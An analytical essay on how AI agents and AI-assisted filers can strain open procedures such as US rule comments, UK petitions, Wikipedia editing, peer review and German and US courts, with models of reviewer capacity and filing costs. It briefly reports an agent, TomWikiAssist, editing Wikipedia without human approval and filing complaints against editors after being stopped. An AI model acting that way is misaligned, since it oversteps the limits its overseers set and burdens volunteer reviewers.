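# Institutional rules built for humans that AI agents can exploit

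## What the rules assume about participants

Many institutions accept contributions from anyone. Government agencies collect comments on draft rules, parliaments count signatures on petitions, Wikipedia lets strangers edit its articles, and scientific journals consider unsolicited manuscripts. The people who wrote the rules could assume that a contributor was a human with limited time, one identity and something to lose. AI agents may have none of these limits, and some of the rules work differently when they take part.

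More than 200 US federal agencies publish proposed rules and receive comments on them through Regulations.gov. To comment, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, the sender types into a text box, attaches any files, marks the comment as individual, organisational or anonymous, and ticks a reCAPTCHA box, a test for telling people from software. A resident might spend two evenings reading a proposed rule, write three paragraphs and never use the form again. An AI agent with a one-line instruction can read the same proposal in a minute, write three paragraphs that cite it, and start on the next proposal. The agency receives two comments that look alike. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, described the reCAPTCHA test as admitting only "real people" when it introduced it (GSA 2021). Such tests no longer reliably keep software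 out, according to Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. Even a reliable test would not stop a person from ticking the box and pasting in whatever an AI system wrote.

### Four open procedures

US federal agencies make many of their regulations through notice-and-comment. An agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may send in "data, views, or arguments", and the agency must consider the relevant material before it issues the final rule with a short statement of its reasons. Courts reviewing a rule also expect the agency to show that it answered every comment raising a significant issue, as the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, explained in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021). The agency does not have to agree with those comments.

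A petition asks a public body to act and offers signatures as evidence of support. According to the UK Government and Parliament's *How petitions work*, a British citizen or UK resident starts a petition on the British site by writing it and finding five supporters. After officials check it against published standards, each citizen or resident may sign once. The government responds to petitions that reach 10,000 signatures. A committee of MPs considers those that reach 100,000 for a debate in Parliament, which almost always takes place.

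Almost anyone can change almost any Wikipedia page. The change normally appears at once, without prior review, and other volunteers then keep, amend or undo it. They settle disagreements by discussion, under policies that volunteers also write. Under one of these policies, the presumption of good faith, editors assume that a contributor means well until there is evidence otherwise. Volunteer administrators can block accounts that disrupt the work.

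In peer review, a journal or conference sends a manuscript to a few specialist reviewers, who usually work unpaid, and an editor accepts or rejects it on their advice. The reviewers mainly judge whether the work is new, whether it matters and whether the evidence supports the claims. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that judging the evidence is often the most laborious part, because reviewers have to reconstruct the reasoning from prose that leaves much of it implicit.

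### Agents, operators and people who write with AI

An AI agent is a system that runs on a language model and takes actions, such as editing, submitting or replying, with some autonomy. Schmitz and colleagues count ordinary consumer chatbots as agents, since most can now use tools such as web search. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) add in *The Coasean Singularity?* that an agent pursues goals on behalf of a human principal. The operator is the person or organisation that starts the agent and can stop it. An AI-assisted participant is a person who takes part in their own name and uses AI to write or research.

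A commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly gives examples that help distinguish these cases. A couple in Kent built Objector, an AI tool that drafts objections to planning applications. A neighbour who uses it and signs the result is an AI-assisted participant. In southern California, more than 20,000 emails opposing a clean-air rule reached the regulator through an AI-powered advocacy platform, and some of the supposed senders did not know that an operator was using their names. An agent acting for a person falls between these two cases, because the person is real and wants the result but may never have read the words.

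A reader cannot tell from the text alone which of these produced it. The Administrative Conference's 2021 category of computer-generated comments covers any comment whose substance came from software, so it would include the Kent neighbour's letter if the neighbour had sent it to a US agency.

Automated participation predates AI agents. Wikipedia has had bots since 2002, and one of them, Lsjbot, had created a million short articles by 2013. Such a script does what its author programmed, so volunteers can review and approve the plan in advance, as Wikipedia requires. Bots for political persuasion were cruder. In the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), the security technologist Bruce Schneier recalls a quarter of a million tweets that repeated the same sentence expressing trust in the Saudi crown prince after the murder of Jamal Khashoggi in 2018. Software can easily find and group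 identical messages.

Agents are harder to group and harder to approve in advance. Officials at the IRS, the US tax agency, told GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress, that AI writes a different comment for each person even when the point is the same. Agents can also pick their own targets. The agent TomWikiAssist wrote Wikipedia articles in early 2026 until editors stopped it, as 404 Media reported in *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. According to its blog, which Gizmodo quotes in *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned*, its operator told it to edit Wikipedia, but it selected the articles and made the changes without human approval. An agent's own blog is weak evidence of how much its operator steered it. There is better evidence that the agent could use the procedures around editing as well as edit articles, because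 The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that it filed a conduct complaint against human editors, which Lsjbot could not have done.

### When a rule is exploitable

Schneier's account of hacking supplies the idea of an exploitable rule. In his Belfer Center essay, he defines a hack as something a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated, and that comes at the expense of some other part of the system. He stresses that this is not cheating, because the hacker follows the rules while defeating their purpose.

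The essay also distinguishes mistakes that participants can exploit from other mistakes. A typing error in the 2017 US tax law left bereaved military families with surprise bills of $10,000 or more, but nobody could use it to pay less. Technology companies, however, could set up on purpose the combination of Irish and Dutch subsidiaries that they used to shift their profits. An exploitable rule lets a participant deliberately obtain a gain that the designers did not intend, without breaking the rule. The gain is a structural advantage when it goes to agents or their operators because of how the rule works.

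Forging names falls outside this definition because a rule against it already exists, whereas an exploitable rule has to be rewritten. Forgery may still be hard to catch. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, and Schneier reports that perhaps half used stolen identities. The Administrative Conference notes that false attribution can lead to criminal prosecution. GSA's terms for organisations posting comments in bulk also forbade fictitious and misappropriated identities. (GSA switched off the bulk tool in August 2025, as Harvard EELP recorded in *GSA Disabled Advocacy Group Comment Tool* (2025), but left the web form open.)

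Heavy use of a procedure is not in itself exploitation. When the IRS proposed rules for a clean-hydrogen tax credit in 2023, interest groups gave their members comment templates, and the public docket holds nearly 30,000 comments. Reading them takes a lot of work, but the procedure exists to let people comment, and the Administrative Conference says it does not regard mass participation as a problem in itself. Much the same holds for a claimant who appeals a benefit decision because a chatbot made the letter easy to write, since the designers presumably meant people with a good case to appeal. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases in which officials or credible outsiders attributed a surge in demand to AI, and most of the cases involved ordinary users acting in good faith.

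Some cases fall between forgery and heavy use, and people were producing them long before agents could. A vexatious litigant, for example, files one meritless claim after another. Each filing is within the litigant's rights, but together they overwhelm the court. Schmitz and colleagues observe that the cost of filing has kept such litigants rare enough for courts to deal with them one at a time. Schneier concedes that the definition of a hack is subjective, and whether the hundredth filing is one depends on what the designers of an open court intended, which they may never have written down.

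### The limits that nobody wrote down

Each of the four procedures leans on some limit that human participants share and that the written rule therefore leaves out.

| Human limit | What designers could take for granted | A rule that leans on it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | A plausible text costs its author time and knowledge | An agency must consider all the relevant matter in the comments it receives |
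| Intention | Somebody meant the contribution, well or badly, and their conduct will show which | Wikipedia editors presume good faith |
| Fatigue | People tire of a dispute and drop it | Wikipedia settles disputes by open-ended discussion and lets editors file conduct complaints |
| Single identity | One participant is one person | A petition counts one signature per person towards its thresholds |
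| Reputation | A contributor has a name and a career to protect | Peer reviewers take much of an author's account of data and methods on trust |

The assumption that participation takes effort has drawn the most attention. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, describe a class of systems that relied on the difficulty of writing to limit the volume of submissions. In the O'Reilly commentary, the central assumption is likewise that each submission represents one person's effort.

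But the limits can fail separately. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed Wikipedia's March 2026 guideline on AI text, says in Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day", which is a point about fatigue. If an operator limited an agent to ten careful edits a day, effort and fatigue would matter much less, but the agent would still have no career to protect.

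### The argument in five steps

The general case that agents can exploit such rules has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The institution has a limited amount of human attention to give to what arrives.
2. A human limit that the rules do not mention keeps the demand for that attention within bounds.
3. Agents loosen the limit for senders more than they lighten the work of readers.
4. The rules forbid readers to discount what arrives, or discourage them from doing so.
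5. So agents, or their operators, gain a structural advantage.

The scarce attention in the first premise is that of editors, software maintainers and reviewers when they decide what to let in, a stage that *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) calls integration. The second premise needs a qualification because the limit is sometimes deliberate. Schmitz and colleagues point out that some governments knowingly tolerate or even maintain administrative burdens (the learning, paperwork and stress of dealing with an office) because these hold down the number of claims.

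The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which can be stated precisely. According to Ma, a system of checking can last only if the effort needed to check one submission (*v*) times the number of submissions (*N*) stays within the checkers' collective capacity (*K*), or *v* × *N* ≤ *K*.

Agents can increase *N* by lowering the cost of submitting. Schmitz and colleagues use a standard economic model in which people submit when the benefit they expect exceeds that cost, so *N* grows as the cost falls. A writer in Computer Weekly put the cost of a council tax appeal with an agent's help at "one click and about 12p". Better tools for readers can reduce *v*, but if *N* grows tenfold while *v* halves, the load is still five times what it was. Agents can also raise *v* by making submissions longer; some letters to German social courts have run past 4,000 pages.

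The fourth premise prevents an overloaded institution from discarding the excess, so its readers have to review everything, even if only superficially. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that once volume persistently exceeds capacity, review becomes nominal, meaning that it still takes place but no longer checks much. This favours the participants who can send the most.

The strength of the argument varies by institution. For notice-and-comment, the first premise, that attention is scarce, is the most open to doubt. The public docket for a 2023 IRS proposal on digital assets has 44,821 comments, and some commenters said they had used AI. IRS officials told GAO that this added to their workload, but that they had enough staff and the volume did not substantially alter their timetable. The IRS was assessing its own performance, however, and GAO still warned that the agency risks being underprepared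 for the next surge. The fourth premise looks much firmer here, because the same officials say they must consider and address every unique comment, whether or not AI generated it.

Petitions put more strain on the third premise. Signing has always been easy, so an agent that writes well adds little, and software can count the signatures without adding to anyone's workload. Drafting many versions of the same petition doesn't help either, because the British site rejects any petition that calls for the same action as one already open. An operator who wants to raise the count needs more signers, real or invented, and inventing them is forgery.

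On Wikipedia, the fourth premise is the doubtful one, because editors may discount work once they know an agent did it. They can block a bot that runs without approval and nominate suspected AI-written articles for speedy deletion. Since March 2026, a guideline has also barred editors from using language models to generate article text, with narrow exceptions. The presumption of good faith therefore protects an agent only until somebody notices that it is one, which took weeks in TomWikiAssist's case, by its own account.

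The third premise is most contested in peer review, because reviewers have the same AI tools as authors. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, were entirely AI-written. Conferences disagree about whether to allow AI in reviewing. In computer architecture, ISCA 2026 forbade it and ASPLOS 2026 permitted it with disclosure, according to *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026). If machines could check papers as easily as they write them, *v* would fall along with the effort of submitting, and the argument would lose its force. Ma doubts that they will. A better generator lets one person produce many more papers, while a better checker still has to work through each one. In the benchmarks Ma cites, automated checkers missed too many significant errors to serve as a filter. Ma's case is weakest in mathematics, where,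 unlike in the other sciences, a program such as Lean can verify a formal proof mechanically.

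## Effort as an unwritten filter

To apply to a public office, a person has to learn that a benefit or procedure exists, work out whether they qualify, write a letter, collect documents and then wait. Few rules make this effort a condition of applying, but it deters many people, including some with weak claims and some who would have succeeded.

### When a claim is worth making

In the cost-benefit model that Schmitz and colleagues use, a person submits a claim when *p* × *B* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of winning, *B* the value of winning and *c* the cost of submitting. Suppose a benefits office refuses to pay €400 of a tenant's heating bill, and the tenant puts the chance of a successful appeal at one in five. The appeal is then worth €80. If two evenings of reading and writing feel like a cost of €100, the tenant drops the matter. If a chatbot drafts the appeal and the cost falls to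 €5, the tenant files it, although the case is no stronger.

People seldom calculate like this, and Schmitz and colleagues accept that stigma and other psychological frictions matter too. They think the model works better for whole populations. Demand rose when earlier technology made it easier to ask. After Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services, reports to the city went up by 33%.

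In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) model a would-be plaintiff who can stay out of court, hire a lawyer, or file alone. Staying out is worth zero. Hiring a lawyer is worth the expected payoff with a lawyer minus the fee. Filing alone is worth the expected payoff without a lawyer, which is usually lower, minus the plaintiff's own effort. The plaintiff files if the better of these last two options is worth at least zero. AI reduces the effort of filing alone and perhaps improves the results, so it should attract both entrants, who would otherwise have stayed out, and switchers, who would otherwise have hired a lawyer. Only entrants increase the number of cases, but switchers can also increase the court's work, because it has to find the legal point without a lawyer's help.

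### Trouble as a sorting device

Some economists have defended burdensome applications. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, use the word "ordeal" for a pure burden that applicants must bear to qualify, such as a tedious procedure or a demeaning test. In their example, two people are eligible for the same payment, but one would gain 100 units of wellbeing from it and the other only 10. If applying reduces each person's wellbeing by 11 units, only the first applies. The money goes to the person who benefits more, and the office does not have to measure need. An AI agent that reduced the burden from 11 units to 1 would undo this sorting, because both people would then gain by applying.

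According to Nichols and Zeckhauser, this defence holds only if such restrictions burden impostors substantially more than the intended recipients. Paperwork may instead burden the intended recipients more. *Ordeal Mechanisms In Targeting*, a study of an Indonesian cash programme, points out that time spent applying costs a rich person more money but may reduce a poor person's wellbeing more. Theory alone therefore cannot settle which of them an ordeal deters.

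*Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) sorts burdens into learning, compliance and psychological costs. The authors accept that many burdens serve legitimate purposes, but warn against measuring a burden in hours. People give extra weight to burdens they face today, so a form that looks trivial to its designer can deter someone who stands to gain a lot from it.

The table sets these three costs beside the abilities that, in the analysis by Schmitz and colleagues, could reduce them.

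| Burden | What it asks of a person | What an AI agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Find out that a service exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply | Look out for entitlements, check personal data against the rules, explain the rules in plain language |
| Compliance | Fill in forms, supply documents, meet deadlines | Write the text, find and attach documents, operate the website, track deadlines |
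| Psychological | Put up with stigma, stress and a loss of control | Remember the case so that the person need not explain it again, chase progress, deal with rejections |

Agents can probably do least about stigma, because a well-written application does not help people who find using a benefit embarrassing. Among Americans who seemed eligible for food stamps but did not receive them, 27% said in a survey that they would not apply, and Moynihan and colleagues report that many did not want to be seen shopping with the stamps.

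### Two ways to fill a queue

When filing takes less effort, the effect on an office depends on how close it already is to capacity. Suppose a court can close 1,000 cases a month and receives 900. It could keep up if arrivals rose to 1,000. If they rose to 1,200, the backlog would grow by 200 cases a month. After a year, 2,400 cases would be waiting, and the court would need almost two and a half months with no new cases to clear them.

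If arrivals stay at 900 a month but each case takes a third longer because the letters are longer, the court can close only 750 cases a month. The backlog then grows by 150 cases a month, which take as much work as 200 old cases. A clerk who counted only new cases would see no change. If both changes happen together, the backlog grows each month by the equivalent of 600 old cases.

Schmitz and colleagues call a rise in the number of requests "quantitative flooding" and a rise in their complexity "qualitative flooding". A limit on how many requests each person may send would do little about qualitative flooding.

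### The search for surges

To find out whether either kind is happening, Schmitz and colleagues compiled their 84 cases by searching 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as health, tax and justice. A language model with web search proposed 2,288 services that AI might be straining. Other model calls then researched and reviewed the candidates, and a human reviewer decided which ones to keep. A case had to meet three criteria:

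- There is a plausible and specific way in which AI makes the service cheaper to use.
- Official statements or another good source show a change in demand that fits this explanation. Rising numbers alone do not suffice.
- The government body itself, or a reputable outside source, attributes the change to AI.

Fewer than 4% of the candidates, spread over 11 jurisdictions, passed. Officials said AI was involved in 58 of the 84 cases, and only outsiders said so in the other 26. Requests became more numerous in 50 cases and more complex in 76, including 42 where both happened.

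The count of 84 is weak evidence of how common flooding is, because the search collected only positive cases. The third criterion excludes surges that nobody has publicly linked to AI and includes any that officials have mistakenly blamed on it. Only 25 cases come with yearly figures, and some of those series were already rising before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Schmitz and colleagues therefore make no causal claim. They argue mainly that, for the link to AI to be wrong, many officials in different countries and services would have had to make the same mistake independently. This argument is more convincing for the complexity of submissions than for their number. An official can often recognise AI text in a long letter, but can't tell from a rising count why more people are writing. Officials may also have read the same news stories, so their judgments may not be independent.

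Autonomous agents hardly appear in the evidence. In 87% of the cases the AI wrote legally sophisticated text, and people almost always did the rest by hand, typically pasting the text into a form or letter. The evidence also includes a few organised campaigns, such as mass freedom-of-information requests and challenges to voter registrations. However, the method may undercount agents, because an agent that fills in a short online form leaves little for an official to notice.

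The strain has been moderate so far. The more serious cases include lawsuits in German social courts, civil claims in Britain and South Korea, and objections to Dutch property valuations. The cost-benefit model predicts strain in these services because a successful claim is worth money or obliges the office to act, and the difficulty of filing had kept demand down.

### German social courts

Germany's social courts decide disputes over pensions, health insurance, disability and basic income support. Benefit claimants pay no court fees, so suing without a lawyer took mostly effort rather than money.

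Applications for emergency orders at the social court in Duisburg rose 53%, from 705 in 2024 to 1,080 in 2025, according to Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026). The rise began in the second half of the year, and many of the applicants had no lawyer. The court attributes much of it to AI, which people use to overcome a language barrier or because they cannot find a specialist lawyer. Many of the letters are extremely long, and some rely on judgments that do not exist. n-tv's *KI-Anträge sorgen für Klagewelle am Sozialgericht* (2026) reported that emergency cases at a court further north had more than doubled in a year. In an interview with Rath (2026) in *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*, the president of the Federal Social Court warned that such applications could block the justice system.

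The judges' association NRV (2026) points out that courts have a duty to examine AI-written submissions carefully, which can make everyone wait longer. *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026), the annual report of Hesse's higher social court, the Hessisches Landessozialgericht, describes judges asking claimants a question and receiving another long AI-written letter with new errors. The report adds that claimants in basic-income cases can hardly find lawyers who will work for the standard fee. A lawyer would have stated the claim briefly, and might have advised the client to drop a hopeless one.

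Total caseloads have grown more slowly than emergency applications. Schmitz and colleagues cite a 55% rise in caseload at some German social courts in 2025, but this probably refers to emergency applications, because total filings rose by 13.4% in Duisburg, 19% in Hesse and, according to Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Brandenburg (2026), 15.6% in Berlin. The increase also started from a low base. Hesse's courts received 20,330 cases in 2025, fewer than the 23,289 they received in 2016. They received 6,138 in the first quarter of 2026, 46% more than a year earlier, and at that pace the 2026 total would exceed that of 2016.

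Besides AI, the Hessisches Landessozialgericht mentions the rising cost of living as a possible cause, and it expects welfare reforms to bring more cases. There is even less evidence from outside the social courts. When asked in the Bundestag about the other branches of the judiciary, the federal government said it had no concrete findings of a current increase in AI-written filings.

Even where a queue is growing, longer letters may not be the reason. In North Rhine-Westphalia, Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026) shows 66,308 new lawsuits in 2025, 9% more than in 2024, and a backlog that grew by about 3,500 to 84,702. Most of that growth came from a drop in the number of lawsuits the courts closed, from 66,029 to 62,755. Had they closed as many as in 2024, the backlog would hardly have grown. Figures from Sozialgericht Duisburg show that cases closed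 per judge rose across the state, from 326 to 339, so it is more likely that the courts had fewer judges at work than that AI-written letters slowed the judges down. However, a larger share of quick emergency cases could be masking some slowdown.

### Americans without lawyers

Filing a civil case in a US federal court costs $405 and requires a complaint that states facts, a legal theory and the court's authority to hear the case. For two decades, about 11% of the cases not brought by prisoners had a party without a lawyer. Shah and Levy found that this share reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025, as the number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. The growth was in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where drafting is much of the work, with essentially none in patent and securities cases.

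Each case also generated more docket entries (filings, orders, hearings and the like). By mid-2025, a self-represented case had 23.3 entries in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. Together with the extra cases, this raised the total number of these entries per court by 158%. *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (Colbert, 2026), written from a law firm that defends such suits in Minneapolis, describes longer complaints, more motions, and filings that looked increasingly professional but remained legally unsound. Judges can no longer take a polished complaint as a sign that somebody competent has looked at the case.

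Shah and Levy do not claim to have shown that AI caused the rise, because everyone gained access to the models at the same time, leaving no comparison group. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that economic hardship and cuts in federal enforcement would explain it at least as well. People who fall behind on their debts get sued and cannot afford a lawyer, and when agencies stop suing for the public, individuals have to sue for themselves.

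Both explanations fit poorly with when the growth happened and who was filing. Almost all of it was among self-represented plaintiffs, whose number nearly doubled, while the number of self-represented defendants fell. The enforcement cuts came in 2025, but the self-represented share had already climbed from 11.4% in fiscal year 2023 to 14.5% in 2024. Hardship might still push people to sue a lender or employer on their own, and according to the Georgetown critique, the self-represented share rose from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), which covers 89 districts and leaves out prisoners, conflicts with that count. It puts the share between 9.5% and 12.1% in every year from 2005 to 2022, including the financial crisis.

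The critique is stronger when it questions how much we can learn from AI detectors. Shah and Levy ran one on 1,600 complaints. It wrongly flagged only one of the 800 from before the AI period, and it flagged 18% of those from early 2026. This partly answers the worry about false alarms, but a detector can also miss AI text, especially after someone has edited it. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 11.33% to 16.94%, so about a third of the later share is new. Yet in civil-rights and other statutory cases, where the share rose especially sharply, only 13.9% of the complaints written without a standard form looked AI-written, after subtracting the pre-AI rate. Either the indicators miss much of the AI help, or something besides AI is also bringing people to court, or both.

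### Whom the filter kept out

So far this account has treated the extra cases as a load on the courts, but research on benefits suggests that the old level of demand was often too low. According to estimates collected by Moynihan and colleagues, nearly everybody entitled to US Social Security pensions receives them, but only about two-thirds of those eligible for food stamps get them. Programmes for poor people have to check who qualifies, which makes more work for applicants. In one survey, 43% of the people eligible for a tax credit for low earners did not know it existed. When the IRS sent reminders to people who seemed eligible but had not claimed, take-up among them rose by 41%.

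Effort screened people partly by education, spare time and money. In *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation*, Herd, Hoynes and colleagues (2023) call administrative burdens both a source and a consequence of inequality. An essay on Schneier on Security notes that the rich could always pay somebody to write for them, and argues that everyone should have such help.

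German figures suggest the same. Sell (2026), in *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut*, reports numbers from advocacy groups on disputes with job centres, the offices that pay basic income support. About a third of the lawsuits that ended in 2025 led to a full or partial correction of the decision. People can also object at an earlier stage, without going to court, and 51% of successful objections succeeded because the office had made an error or left something undone. People who received similarly faulty decisions and didn't challenge them presumably lost money they were owed.

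The welfare association VdK (2026) notes that new social court cases fell by 182,099 between 2010 and 2024, and links the decline to obstacles and lost trust. If that is right, part of the present surge consists of disputes that would have reached the courts in an earlier decade. But fewer disputed decisions could also explain the decline.

### Telling unmet need from weak claims

When AI removes the effort of filing a claim, the success rate should fall if that effort mainly held back weak claims and hold steady if it mainly held back good ones. The overall rate can obscure how the added claims fare, which is what matters. Suppose 270 of 900 claims (30%) succeeded before filing became easier, and 300 of 1,200 (25%) succeeded afterward. The drop looks modest, but only 30 of the 300 added claims succeeded. Still, those 30 people obtained something they were entitled to and would otherwise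 have gone without.

In Saxony, claimants won 21.22% of the lawsuits that judges decided in 2025, down from 23.35% in 2024, according to Medienservice Sachsen. The rate had already fallen from 26.34% in 2022, so the latest drop may not mean that claims have become weaker. Lawsuits take more than 20 months on average in Hesse, so many of the cases that judges decided in 2025 must predate the surge. The rate also excludes people who got their money because the authority conceded or settled. Saxon authorities conceded 1,403 lawsuits and settled 576 in 2025, while claimants withdrew 5,643.

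The American figures are somewhat more favourable to the new filers. Shah and Levy see little change in the quality of self-represented cases, and Georgetown Law reads the same data as showing slightly fewer losses and more settlements. If nearly twice as many people sue and the success rate holds, nearly twice as many succeed. But Levy says in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that self-represented litigants still very rarely win, and the early outcomes cover only cases that ended quickly. Cohen-Sasson reports that AI-style drafting is not confined to people who sue repeatedly, which counts against blaming the rise on a few vexatious litigants.

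Researchers could separate the two explanations by offering AI drafting help to a random half of the people who receive a refusal, then asking specialists to judge every resulting claim without knowing which group it came from. Comparing the groups would show how many good claims and how many hopeless ones the effort of drafting had deterred. A simpler test would use emergency applications, which Hesse's courts close in 1.2 months on average. In 2025, applicants there won 10% of decided emergency applications in full and 6% in part. Duisburg's surge began in the middle of that year. If its court published success rates for each half-year, separately for applicants with and without a lawyer, researchers could see whether the newcomers' claims were weaker.

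## The presumption of good faith in wiki editing

Courts and benefit offices examine a claim before acting on it, whereas Wikipedia publishes an edit before volunteers decide whether to examine it. How closely they look depends partly on how much they trust the editor, and Wikipedia has a written rule that they should presume good faith.

### A claim about intention

Under Wikipedia's guideline on assuming good faith, editors assume that other people do not mean to damage Wikipedia, even when their actions damage it. This assumption is about motives and does not imply that an edit is accurate or should stay. An editor who finds a wrong date can correct it at once and criticise the person who added it, but should not blame the mistake on malice without specific evidence. The presumption no longer applies when there is obvious evidence against it, such as vandalism. People who repeatedly break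 policy face sanctions whatever their motives.

The guideline makes this distinction most explicitly for copyright. Editors assume that someone who uploads a photograph intends to comply with the law, but not that they have complied. Even a well-meaning uploader has to document the image, and other editors may delete it if the documentation is inadequate.

Editors of an open wiki have good reason to assume that strangers mean well. Most future regulars arrive without knowing the rules, and what looks like sabotage is usually a newcomer's misunderstanding. If an editor mistakenly trusts a vandal, someone can undo the damage with a click, but falsely accusing a beginner of vandalism may drive away a person who would have contributed to Wikipedia for years.

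*Assuming Good Faith Online* (2024), by the legal scholar Eric Goldman, argues that trusting users was reasonable on the early internet because they were few and resembled one another. They also met repeatedly, others could often trace what they did, and many wanted to build a reputation. These conditions weakened as millions of people came online. When the Los Angeles Times launched a wiki feature in 2005, vandals overran it, and the newspaper shut it down within 48 hours. Goldman concludes that new services have to plan for malicious users from the start, but warns that a service that restricts users too much will leave well-meaning people with little they can do.

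### What good faith can mean for an agent

Goldman was mainly worried about spammers, trolls and state-sponsored attackers. With AI agents, there may be no malice. Suppose an amateur historian tells an agent to improve Wikipedia's articles on the churches of one county. The agent adds 40 paragraphs that cite real books, and the historian reads none of them. The presumption of good faith is correct here, because the historian does want to help, but other editors can't tell from it whether anybody opened the books.

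Good intentions used to be a rough sign of care among human contributors, because someone who meant well and spent an evening on a paragraph had probably read the source. Wikipedia's information page on large language models describes an informal social contract in which editors put significant effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. A well-meaning operator can use an agent to contribute without making that effort. Promising care also takes an agent no effort. TomWikiAssist, for example, wrote on its user page that it took responsibility for verifying its sources.

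The same gap can arise when a person pastes in a chatbot's text without reading it, but other editors can ask that person what the source says. With an agent, they can question the operator only if they know who the operator is, and the operator may never have seen the edit.

A rule can address what an AI agent is able to do without settling whether a language model has intentions. Libera.Chat, a chat network that many open-source software projects use, has a policy of this kind. According to its *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026*, staff assume that a language model may end up "spuriously taking any action its harness allows it to take", where the harness is the software that connects the model to its tools. Wikipedia editors who adopted this approach would ask what an account can change and who would repair any damage, rather than what its motives are.

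### When checking is worth the time

A volunteer who sees a new edit has to decide whether to check it. Let *p* be the share of bad edits among edits of that kind, *d* the time needed to repair a bad edit later, and *c* the time needed to check one edit. Leaving an edit unchecked takes *p* × *d* of repair time on average. Checking it takes *c*, assuming that a check catches every bad edit and that fixing one on the spot takes no extra time. Checking therefore saves time when *p* × *d* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*d*.

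Suppose checking an edit takes 5 minutes and repairing a bad one later takes 60. Checking every edit then saves time only if more than 5/60, or about 8%, of edits are bad. If 10 out of 100 are bad, checking them all takes 500 minutes and saves 600. If fluent text raises the time per check to 15 minutes, the threshold rises to 25%, and checking the same 100 edits takes 1,500 minutes to save 600. Volunteers who wanted only to save time would then skip the checks and let all ten bad edits through. If the longer check also missed a fifth of the bad edits, the threshold would be about 31%.

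These times are illustrative, but there are reasons to think that AI text takes longer to check. Careless human edits often have bad spelling or a missing citation, but AI text can be false without these signs. The information page's example is the "greater-toothed pademelon", an animal that does not exist. When someone mentioned it to Google's Gemini, the model generated a reply placing it in Queensland wildlife preserves, where visitors might see its tracks. 404 Media has reported on AI translations of Wikipedia articles that swapped sources or cited unrelated material. A reader can see in seconds that a citation is there, but has to open the source to learn whether it supports the sentence.

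*Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) provides one real figure that helps estimate *p*. Wiki Education, an organisation that teaches people to write for Wikipedia, examined 3,078 articles from its courses, and 178 of them, about 6%, were flagged as AI-written. Even if all 178 were bad and all the others good, the share of bad articles would be below the 8% threshold, so checking articles at random would not save time. But if most of the 178 were bad, checking those alone would be well worth the time. Volunteers therefore benefit a lot if they can guess which text came from a model.

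Their third option is to remove edits without checking them, which wastes the good ones. If replacing a good edit takes *g* minutes, each removal wastes (1 − *p*) × *g* minutes on average. The table shows which option takes the least time on average when a repair takes 60 minutes and replacing a good edit takes 20.

| Time to check one edit | Leave unchecked | Check each edit | Remove without checking |
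|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Fewer than 8% are bad | 8% to 75% are bad | More than 75% are bad |
| 15 minutes | Fewer than 25% are bad | Never cheapest | More than 25% are bad |

When a check takes 15 minutes, checking edits individually never takes less time than both leaving them all and removing them all. The three options take the same time if exactly 25% of the edits are bad, and at any other share either leaving or removing them is faster than checking. This result is sensitive to what the good edits are worth. If replacing one took 40 minutes, checking would be the fastest option when between 25% and about 63% of the edits were bad. It is hard to know what an account's good edits are worth without reading them.

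The calculation also leaves out who is affected. Checking an edit takes a volunteer's time now, while somebody else usually has to repair a missed error later, and readers may believe the error in the meantime. Volunteers may therefore check less than would be best for the encyclopedia.

### How Wikipedia changed its rules

Wikipedia's editors were slow to write rules specifically for AI. In October 2023 they overwhelmingly rejected a proposal to make a draft page on language models a formal rule, according to Wikipedia's timeline of these discussions. One reason not to have such a rule was that existing policies already required editors to cite reliable sources, avoid original research and respect copyright. In early 2026, *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, written by the volunteers who track down AI text, still described those policies as covering many of the concerns.

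The first major change, in August 2025, made deletion faster. Deleting an article normally involves a discussion of about a week. A new criterion for speedy deletion let an administrator delete a page immediately if it could plausibly have been written only by a language model and nobody seemed to have given it a reasonable review. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* argued that people who can generate bogus text quickly are a problem unless others can delete it just as fast. The criterion was deliberately narrow. *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* explains that promotional language or frequent dashes are not enough on their own, and the information page on language models describes the qualifying signs as technical and seldom applicable.

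On 24 November 2025, Wikipedia introduced a short guideline that editors should not use large language models to generate new articles "from scratch" (Willison, 2025). It did not cover existing articles, so an agent could add ten paragraphs to an old article without breaking it. Reporters' Lab found that many editors regarded the guideline as a placeholder.

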